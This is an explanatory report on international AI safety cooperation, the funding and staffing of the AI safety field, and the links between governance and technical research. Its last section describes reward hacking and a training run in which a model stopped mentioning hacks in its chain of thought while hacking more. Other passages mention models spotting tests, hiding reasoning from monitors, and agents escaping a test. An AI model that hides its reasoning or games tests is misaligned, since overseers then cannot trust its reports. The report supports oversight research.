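Cross-border work on catastrophic AI risk has produced shared assessments of the evidence, a series of declarations, and a plan for the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents. None of this yet limits what a company or government may build.

National rules have limited reach. A developer that dislikes one country's licensing law could train its models in another, and people anywhere can download an open model within hours of its release. The EU regulates every general-purpose model on its market, wherever the developer trained it, but a foreign company can still use a dangerous model internally. A rival government that wants its own companies to keep developing AI is harder to deal with. A country that slows down alone may mostly change which country is ahead, as in the models of races between companies.

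A government considering a limit on AI would want to know whether the danger is real, what its rivals would accept, and whether it would find out if they cheated. Agreement is easier because nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese, so a deal between those two governments would cover most of the danger.

### A common account of the evidence

Governments at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. Experts nominated by governments and international organisations comment on drafts but don't control the text. The report makes no policy recommendations, so governments with opposing policies can support the same account of the evidence. Even so, the United States declined to back the second edition, published in February 2026.

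That edition concluded that AI had continued to improve, especially at mathematics, coding and working autonomously, although its abilities were uneven. Several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Models had also become better at telling tests apart from real use.

The experts disagreed about how likely people are to lose control of AI, how fast AI will improve by 2030, and whether it will help cyberattackers more than defenders. They judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. But Anthropic announced Mythos two months later, and the Hugging Face attack followed in July. A yearly report can't keep up with changes like these, though shorter updates have also come out.

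The UN now has a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, so it can say little about war between great powers, which is one of the main routes to catastrophe.

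Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel and helped write the EU's code of practice. Agreement between the two reports would therefore not be fully independent confirmation.

### What experts agree on in private meetings

Unofficial meetings let experts from rival countries explore ideas that their governments aren't ready to propose. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, home of the foundation that later developed the Dumfries House Principles. Bengio and Stuart Russell took part, as did Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed that no AI system should:

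- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things

Remarkably, senior Chinese and Western scientists agreed on this list, but it is hard to apply. For example, the Hugging Face attack was an autonomous cyberattack, but it may not have caused "serious" losses. The list also doesn't require anyone to respond when a system crosses a line. At their next meeting, in Venice, the experts asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies and to fund research on verification.

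The idea of red lines has spread since then. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of leading AI companies, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). Less than a month before that deadline, governments had not done so.

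Nuclear policy offers a more promising sign. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. American and Chinese experts had been discussing military AI in unofficial meetings for years, including a series run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua. But both governments had obvious reasons to want this anyway, so the meetings may only have shown each side that the other would agree.

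### Summits and declarations

| Occasion | Who signed | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | 28 governments and the EU, including the US and China | Cooperation on the risks of frontier AI |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | 27 governments and the EU, without China | A promise to develop shared risk thresholds |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Over 60 signatories, without the US and UK | "Inclusive, open" AI |
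| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | 86 countries, including the US and China | "Safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI |
| Joint statement, September 2026 | 21 countries and the European Commission, without the US and China | Mandatory testing, shared incident reports, a possible international institution |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies, without the US and China | Common evaluations, shutdown mechanisms, early warnings |

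Declarations that both the United States and China sign tend to require little. The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* notes that the New Delhi text contains no binding commitments. In Seoul, governments made a more specific promise to identify the point at which a model's risks become unacceptable without safeguards, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reported. They hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit, but the summit ended without agreed thresholds.

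The joint statement of September 2026 (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026) makes stronger demands. It asks companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

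By 22 September, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the Dutch government's call on frontier AI control, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). None of the signatories hosts a leading developer, but they have some leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips.

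Britain, France and Japan did sign the Paris declaration seven weeks later, as did Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI are not signatories. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". Signatories also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards, but only those that national authorities have set or recognised, so this promise requires nothing of a company in a country without such standards.

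### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The Biden administration had held one round with China in Geneva in 2024. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly the same week that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

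After Xi's visit to Washington, the US and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue to be held in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). But two days before the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global AI rules, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

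A warning channel between governments could still prevent a disaster. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked American hospitals. Without a quick explanation from Beijing, Washington might think the Chinese government had ordered the attack. But a government that had ordered it would also call it an accident, so Beijing would need to support its explanation with evidence, such as the company's records.

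The channel also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore want the two governments to make a habit of talking before a crisis.

### What a verified halt would require

The most demanding proposal is an international halt to dangerous AI development. Barnett and Scher would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping development on demand. The halt would last until researchers had good reason to be confident that development could safely resume, which might take decades.

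The first task would be to count chips. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them, so inspectors could start from factory records. A draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At half its peak speed, an H100 does about 5 × 10^14 operations per second, so a cluster at that limit would need

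10^24 / (16 × 5 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds,

or about four years, to reach the banned amount.

However, many chips have already left the factory, and some are unaccounted for. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The upper end would be enough for more than ten clusters of 16,000 chips, the size used in the earlier training run example.

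Inspectors would then have to find out what the registered chips were doing. A halt could let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would need to distinguish use from training. They could monitor power consumption and the traffic between chips, or require operators to log their computations so that inspectors could rerun a random sample. But training by reinforcement learning consists largely of a model attempting tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use. Close inspection could also expose commercial or military secrets.

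Barnett and Scher's agenda also covers the security of model weights and algorithmic secrets, since a thief with either would need far fewer chips. Better methods would weaken the limits even without theft. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then after ten years 16 chips could do in a day and a half what once took them four years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits or, as in MIRI's draft treaty, restrict research into more efficient methods. Restricting research is much more intrusive than counting chips and much harder to verify.

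Finally, the treaty would need penalties. States could demand an explanation, cut off chip supplies, impose sanctions and, in the worst case, disable a data centre. The UN Security Council couldn't order any of this against the United States or China, because each has a veto. The main deterrent for either country would be the threat of the other resuming development, which works only while both prefer the halt to a race.

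### Objections to a halt

Many people think a halt is infeasible. The American government rejects much weaker international rules, and even Amodei, who supports pacing, opposes a pause. Barnett and Scher reply that countries can build an Off Switch before they agree that they need to use it, and that the switch would also help against terrorism. This is a good argument for starting on verification, which takes years and would be useful for milder limits too. But it gives less reason to expect a halt, because governments that build the switch may never agree to use it.

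Critics also expect countries to cheat, as some have before. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret bioweapons programme after joining it. Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from international inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War.

Supporters can reply that inspectors only have to find a secret project before it succeeds, not catch every violation. Suppose they have a 5 percent chance each month of finding a hidden cluster. The training run in the earlier example would take about 530 days on 1,600 chips, which would give inspectors a 59 percent chance of finding it in time. On 16,000 chips it would take 53 days, and the chance would drop to 9 percent. The larger cluster would be easier to spot because it would use roughly 20 megawatts of electricity, but the example shows why inspectors need an accurate count of chips.

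The third objection is that a halt would concentrate power. Whoever ran it could inspect data centres everywhere and decide who could use large amounts of computation. At the Security Council in September, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face said that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. Roytburg reports that Pakistan warned against safety measures becoming "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan belongs to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

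Barnett and Scher acknowledge this danger but think a national race to dominate AI would be worse. A treaty could also limit the danger by covering only large clusters and expiring unless states renewed it. Those limits suit a pause of a year or two better than one lasting decades, because a long pause would need inspectors with long-term powers and someone to decide when to end it.

Governments could first test international cooperation on AI through narrow agreements. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei proposed to the Security Council that countries begin with agreements such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, then build systems for evaluating frontier AI and verifying one another's commitments. Most countries have already renounced biological weapons, so they would give up little by agreeing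 to the ban, though it would be hard to verify.

### What binds anyone so far

None of the summit texts is legally binding, and neither is the September statement or the Paris declaration. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it. But it focuses on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it doesn't require countries to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

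The rules that do cross borders are unilateral. The EU's AI Act applies to American companies that sell models in Europe, and American export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy. The chip controls may slow China down, but they also make it harder to persuade China that safety proposals aren't another way to hold it back. Roytburg reports that loosening the controls was one of Xi's main requests in September. The United States could offer to sell China more chips if inspectors can check where they are and how they are used. This would give China more computing power and cost the United States some of its lead, but it would also give the two countries their first working test of verification.

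## Who pays for and staffs this work, and does that bias it?

About 500 people worked full time on non-technical AI safety in 2025, and a few philanthropists paid for much of their work. Some of the staff later take jobs at AI companies, and some of the philanthropists have become richer through those companies' success. These ties probably bias what people in the field choose to study more than what they conclude, though there is little direct evidence of either effect.

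### The size of the field

The figure of 500 comes from a count of people at 49 organisations that work on AI policy, governance or advocacy. The same researcher estimated that about 600 people do technical safety research. He looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and publications, then made an informed guess. At large AI companies he tried to include only teams that work on safety full time, which leaves out people who do so occasionally.

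| | Governance, policy and advocacy | Technical safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Active organisations in 2025 | 49 | 67 |
| Full-time staff in 2025 | 500 | 604 |
| His earlier estimate for 2022 | 100 | 300 |
| Estimated yearly growth in staff | 30% | 21% |
| Staff in 2022 if that growth rate is right | About 230 | About 340 |

Much of the apparent fivefold growth in governance work over three years probably comes from an earlier undercount. If the field grew by 30 percent a year, it already had about 230 people in 2022, so the earlier estimate left out more than half of them. The 2025 count may also be too low, since new organisations are easy to overlook. At the same growth rates, there would be about 650 people in governance and 730 in technical research by late 2026.

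Spending is harder to estimate. If each of the 500 people cost $200,000 a year, including overheads, governance work would have cost about $100 million in 2025. The true figure could easily be half or double that.

### Philanthropists, companies and governments

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving says its AI governance grants typically provide $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. A small institute can therefore depend on whether one funder renews its grant.

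In its latest call for proposals, Coefficient Giving excluded projects without major relevance to catastrophic risk. It told applicants that knowing its general outlook would probably improve their chances, but that it expected many strong applicants to disagree with most of its staff. After the call closed, it said its staff would spend more time finding gaps in the field, according to a copy of the notice on the grants website Granted AI. That could help fill those gaps, but it also gives the funder more say over what people study.

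Much of the new funding will come from AI companies' shares. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of theirs. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) estimates that $40 billion a year is waiting on two companies' stock market listings. Much of this money may go to other causes. In October, for example, Coefficient Giving promised future proceeds from its AI and biosecurity investments to a malaria charity, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

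This makes the field's income depend on the companies its members want to restrain. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who also funds safety work, have much of their wealth in AI. Both were early investors in Anthropic. If a foundation had 60 percent of its assets in AI companies and a new law cut the value of those shares by 20 percent, the foundation would lose 12 percent of its assets. Its grantees might then lose income because a policy they supported had passed.

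AI companies also pay for some of this work directly, through membership fees, research grants and salaries. They may want to reduce the danger, but they also gain credibility, early warning of new rules and a chance to hire good people. The conflict of interest is most direct when a company pays its own auditor.

Governments pay for public testing centres and some outside research. They may want expertise that is independent of AI companies, but also a strong national AI industry. Their aims can change after an election. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of the Trump administration revoking Biden's executive order and turning the federal AI safety institute into CAISI. A researcher with only government funding could lose it for political reasons, so having several kinds of funder offers some protection.

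### Moving between employers

Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 report on California's AI law, offers a small sample of how people move between jobs in the field. It names 18 writers and advisers, and according to its footnotes, six have changed employers since doing the work.

| Person | Employer during the work | Employer at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Chen | University of Oxford | California Office of Emergency Services |
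| Stephen Clare | Independent | Coefficient Giving |
| Alasdair Phillips-Robins | Carnegie Endowment | Coefficient Giving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Carnegie Endowment | Anthropic |
| Dean Ball | Foundation for American Innovation | OpenAI |
| Marta Ziosi | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Ada Lovelace Institute |

Two people went to the field's largest funder, two to AI companies, one to state government and one to another research institute. Some of these moves bear on SB 53. Chen joined the office that receives incident reports under the law. Cuéllar helped lead the expert group that shaped it and now works for a company that has to obey it.

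A third is a large share, but these 18 people are not a random sample. Even if they were, the share for the whole field could be from about 16 to 56 percent. The footnotes also can't show whether anyone changed a recommendation to please a future employer.

Moving between organisations has benefits too. Regulators need people who understand frontier models, but AI companies can usually pay them more. Von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, notes that lending staff between organisations builds expertise but raises the same worries about a revolving door. The greatest risk of bias may come before someone moves, when they are still writing about a company they hope to join. Carnegie's footnotes are better than no disclosure, but readers would learn more from the date job talks began.

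### How companies can capture policy

Regulatory capture is a state in which rules come to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), studied the risk of it in American AI policy. They held 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. These were the channels of influence the experts mentioned most:

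| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling lawmakers that rules would lose America an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding labs, or providing the computing power they need |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Treating only the people who build AI as experts |
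| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles and events |

Most of these experts worried more about weak or absent rules than about big companies seeking strict rules to keep out competitors, which is what people often mean by "capture". Only three interviews covered the use of regulation to affect competition. Most of the experts also thought American AI policy had not yet been captured.

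The table shows which channels experts considered important, not how much those channels changed policy. The interviewer first showed the experts a list of possible channels, which may have influenced their answers. The study is also old for this subject. Only four experts considered donations and gifts an important channel, but the industry has since become a major election donor.

Wei and colleagues propose building technical expertise in government and civil society, so that officials rely less on companies for facts. They also want stricter ethics rules for officials who leave for industry, more disclosure of lobbying, and a role for civil society before anyone drafts a bill. Most of the experts doubted that transparency alone would be enough.

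They also propose independent funding for universities, think tanks and auditors. In AI governance, much of that money comes from philanthropists. Foundations can set an agenda by choosing which problems they will pay people to study, much as companies do by telling lawmakers which problems matter.

### Lobbying and elections in 2026

| Type of spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, July to September | $7.5 million |
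| Federal lobbying by Meta, July to September | $5.9 million |
| Donations by AI companies and their leaders to political groups before the midterms | Over $180 million |
| Spending by AI super PACs on House and Senate races | $79 million |

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61 percent more on lobbying than in the same months of 2025. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives Meta's figure. Lobbying totals don't show what a company asked for. Anthropic spent more than OpenAI in the first half of the year, $3.53 million compared with $2.22 million according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, although it had been more willing to support regulation.

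The $180 million figure comes from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) and includes donations to groups that don't disclose their donors. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) identifies two main networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

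Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary. Public First spent about $15 million for him, but he lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and didn't oppose regulation.

Public First's spending shows that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a safety group, was wrong when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Three weeks before the election, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Leading the Future had received no new donations in the previous quarter and that safety groups had become a major source of election money. But Public First isn't independent of the industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million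 himself and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the nonprofit didn't use the money for elections.

The election results are weak evidence of what this spending achieved. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, but possibly for reasons unrelated to AI. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general election races. Spending can also affect policy without changing who wins, if a legislator drops a bill to avoid becoming the next target.

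### Does catastrophic risk distract from present harms?

Critics say warnings about future disasters distract from harms such as discrimination and surveillance. In an interview with the journalist Garrison Lovely, Bengio called the choice between AI ethics and AI safety a false one.

Research on catastrophic AI risk and work on AI's current effects have partly separate funders. Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations with a $500 million commitment, pays for work on AI's effects on communities, schools and the economy. Its first grants, described in the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, went to groups including the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, according to Granted AI (2026). Ending catastrophic-risk research wouldn't automatically send its money to groups like these.

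In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but not less worried about immediate harms. Legislators' attention may work differently because they can pass only a few AI laws a year. The drafters of the EU's code of practice, for example, kept firm requirements on catastrophic risks while weakening those on discrimination. The criticism is more convincing when applied to negotiations like that than to public opinion or funding.

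### Does it protect large companies?

Another accusation is that safety rules help large AI companies shut out smaller rivals. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who act hastily may open the way to regulatory capture, because they rely on the dominant companies for expertise. One expert told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up.

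*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* also warns that companies could capture a central regulator. But it says that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors, and have more often used existing rules to their advantage. Its author, Dean Ball, later joined OpenAI.

Whether a rule protects large companies depends on its details. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to large developers, so a start-up avoids most of the cost. A licence that every developer needed would be a greater barrier to start-ups, as would a standard that three leading companies wrote for everyone else. The accusation that large companies use regulation to protect themselves also doesn't fit Leading the Future, which wants fewer rules and whose backers include some of the richest people in AI. A critic could test the accusation by finding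 out which clauses the large companies asked for and whether smaller developers would have to pay to comply with them.

### Does a small network have too much influence?

Some critics think a few wealthy donors have bought too much influence over AI policy. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was helping fund AI advisers in Congress through a fellowship programme, though technology companies have funded congressional staff too. Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that a nonprofit close to the safety movement is paying for news coverage of AI.

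Bass (2026) went further on X in September, claiming that METR and many other safety groups can't judge Anthropic independently because they depend on a foundation with a large stake in it, and that they profit from public fear of AI. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments, and it publicly criticised the company's August risk report. A long slowdown, which some safety groups want, would probably also reduce the value of Anthropic's shares, so donors trying to protect those shares would have little reason to encourage one.

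A less dramatic bias is more likely, arising from who applies for funding and who enters the field. Coefficient Giving may welcome disagreement about which policies would work, but someone who thinks catastrophic risk is negligible has little reason to apply to a programme for reducing it. People who worry about AI are also more likely to choose this career. As a result, there may be too little research into whether the danger is exaggerated, even if every researcher is honest.

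Other funders can correct some of this. The paper by Summerfield and others that compared research on scheming AI with the ape-language studies came largely from Britain's government-funded AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving could also set aside money for sceptics and let someone outside its usual network choose them. A funder with AI investments could publish how much of its wealth is in each company, so readers would know when a grantee was assessing a company its funder had invested in, or a competitor.

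### Should safety researchers work at AI companies?

Many of the people best placed to reduce the danger from AI work for the companies that create it. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry. He accused both companies of "playing with our lives" in the race to build AI that can improve itself, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Others had resigned with similar warnings, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

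*Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk then rose sharply, and that company leaders added to it by calling for a slowdown. Coxon's resignation may have encouraged those calls, but Amodei gave other reasons for his call, including the attack on Hugging Face.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his departure in early October. He wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" but that this no longer worked as AI became more capable. He wanted AI companies to plan as nuclear plants do, with enough layers of protection that one human mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its testing systems and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety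 staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

A few days later, Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, asked researchers to follow. He argued that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of getting the next model ready to ship. He also quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who kept their heads down and tried to make their own work as safe as possible because they expected the race to happen anyway.

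Bengio has an interest in researchers taking his advice, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that would benefit if they did. LawZero is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he writes in the essay that it needs "people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, which gives researchers a real alternative.

Bengio concedes that there are good reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. They can find a flaw while there is still time to fix it, and outside assessors depend on them for honest answers. If the most worried researchers leave, less worried ones may replace them. Former employees also lose access, so their knowledge of the company soon goes out of date.

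Staying at the company has downsides that are harder to see. A safety researcher may help the company release its next model sooner, and a respected one makes the company look more responsible than it is. Employees also often own shares, which gives them a personal reason to believe the company's course is acceptable. They can give the money from those shares to safety work, but then they need the company to keep growing to fund that work.

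Whether an employee should stay at an AI company depends largely on whether their job gives them the power to stop anything. In the week Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's own safety tests. The people who ran those tests had a good reason to stay. But OpenAI's executives had reportedly dismissed earlier internal warnings, and an employee whose warnings are dismissed has much less to lose by leaving and making them in public.

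## How do governance work and technical safety research depend on each other?

OpenAI needed tests that GPT-6.1 Astra could fail, and managers willing to act on the results, before it could shelve the model. Technical safety research supplies such tests, and governance work tries to make sure that someone acts on the results. Each achieves much less without the other, but people disagree about which should get additional researchers and funding.

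### What a rule needs from research

Suppose a law forbids companies to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, unless safeguards stop it from doing so. To enforce this law, a regulator needs a test for that ability, a passing threshold, and a safeguard that works.

The test may miss what the model can do. Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers often give a model fewer attempts, less computing power or weaker tools than its users will have. For example, if a model completes a dangerous task in 10 percent of attempts, a tester who allows five attempts has only a 41 percent chance of seeing it succeed. A user who tries 50 times will almost certainly succeed. Rewording a prompt slightly can also change the result, so two honest testers could disagree about whether the model passed.

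Other industries set limits as probabilities. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. A legislature could set a similar limit for AI now, since how much risk to accept is partly a political question, but no developer could yet show that its model met the limit.

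AI companies often measure how much risk a model adds to some baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. This is easier, but the baseline changes with each new model. If each model adds 5 percent to the risk from the one before, each increase looks small, but after ten releases the risk is 63 percent higher. A fixed baseline would avoid this problem. The EU's code of practice calls for a safety margin to allow for weak tests and safeguards that fail, but Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave it out.

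Safeguards also vary in reliability. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, and early evidence suggests that this can prevent a model from learning a complex subject. Filtering works less well against simple tendencies such as toxic language. "Unlearning" methods are meant to remove knowledge after training, but users can often restore it with further training or clever prompts. In one public competition, people carried out more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. A law requiring safeguards that nobody could defeat would therefore ban nearly every capable model, while under a weaker requirement, lawmakers would have to decide how many successful attacks are too many.

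Policymakers already ask for several other things that researchers can't fully supply:

| What policymakers want | What is missing | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI-generated content | Watermarks, or hidden signals, that are known to work well enough and will keep working as AI improves | Reuel and colleagues |
| Export controls on only the chips that matter for frontier AI | A reliable way to tell which features of a chip matter | Reuel and colleagues |
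| Reports of very large training runs | A way for cloud companies to recognise these runs without invading customers' privacy, even if a customer splits a run between accounts | Reuel and colleagues |
| Thorough outside evaluations | A way to give assessors deep access while protecting both the company's secrets and the assessors' results | Ziosi and colleagues |
| A written argument that a model is safe to release | A way to allow for dangers that nobody has thought of | Ziosi and colleagues |
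| A judgement of a model's overall risk | A way to combine harms as different as cyberattacks and discrimination | Ziosi and colleagues |

Reuel and colleagues first published their list in 2024, so some of its gaps may have narrowed. In one of their examples, a government had to act before the science was ready. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia's A800 chip complied with the rules but could still handle complex AI tasks, and it sold very well in China until the United States tightened the rules a year later.

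Solving one problem can make another worse. For instance, wider access to a model helps outsiders find its flaws but also gives thieves more opportunities to steal it. Engineers can reduce this conflict, but someone still has to decide how much secrecy to give up for better scrutiny.

### What research needs from institutions

More science would not close every gap. Ziosi and colleagues label some of their open problems as a lack of scientific consensus and others as a failure to apply what people already agree on. The second group includes the independence of outside assessors and companies' control over how they use their own models internally. The main obstacle to solving these two problems is that companies have too little reason to change.

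Researchers also need access that only companies can give. Tests that look only at a model's answers miss risks that show up in its inner workings or training data. METR could study how fast Anthropic was improving its models only because Anthropic gave it access.

Good tests are also expensive. A realistic test of whether a model helps people carry out an attack may need many qualified participants and a lot of computing power. Few organisations outside the AI companies can pay for this, so a government that wants independent results may have to fund the tests.

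Time matters because developers can release a new model before anyone has built the right test for it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which turned out to be very good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. This ability could help a model hide misbehaviour from anyone who reads its reasoning. Nobody knew the model had this ability when Google released it, because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet.

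Even when researchers have access, money and time, their discoveries change little unless someone is required to use them. A finding about chains of thought shows how research can support a rule, and why someone must then enforce it.

### From a finding to a rule

Developers can often catch reward hacking by reading a model's chain of thought. For example, a model that changes a test so that faulty code passes may describe the shortcut there. Penalising the model for such thoughts could teach it to stop writing about shortcuts while still taking them.

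Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case in which this seems to have happened by accident. In a small training run that wasn't part of any product, a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng quotes the results:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of words related to hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the model's solutions that are associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
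| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who only counted suspicious words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half. If the 26 percent rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46.

In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the system that scored the model, and the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacks, but weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra hacking, since models can also learn more shortcuts during ordinary training. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model, but researchers at OpenAI had reported a similar effect in 2025.

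Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A regulator could make this practice a rule, requiring developers to keep chains of thought out of training scores and disclose any exceptions. The rule would take little effort to follow and would help preserve a source of evidence that assessors rely on.

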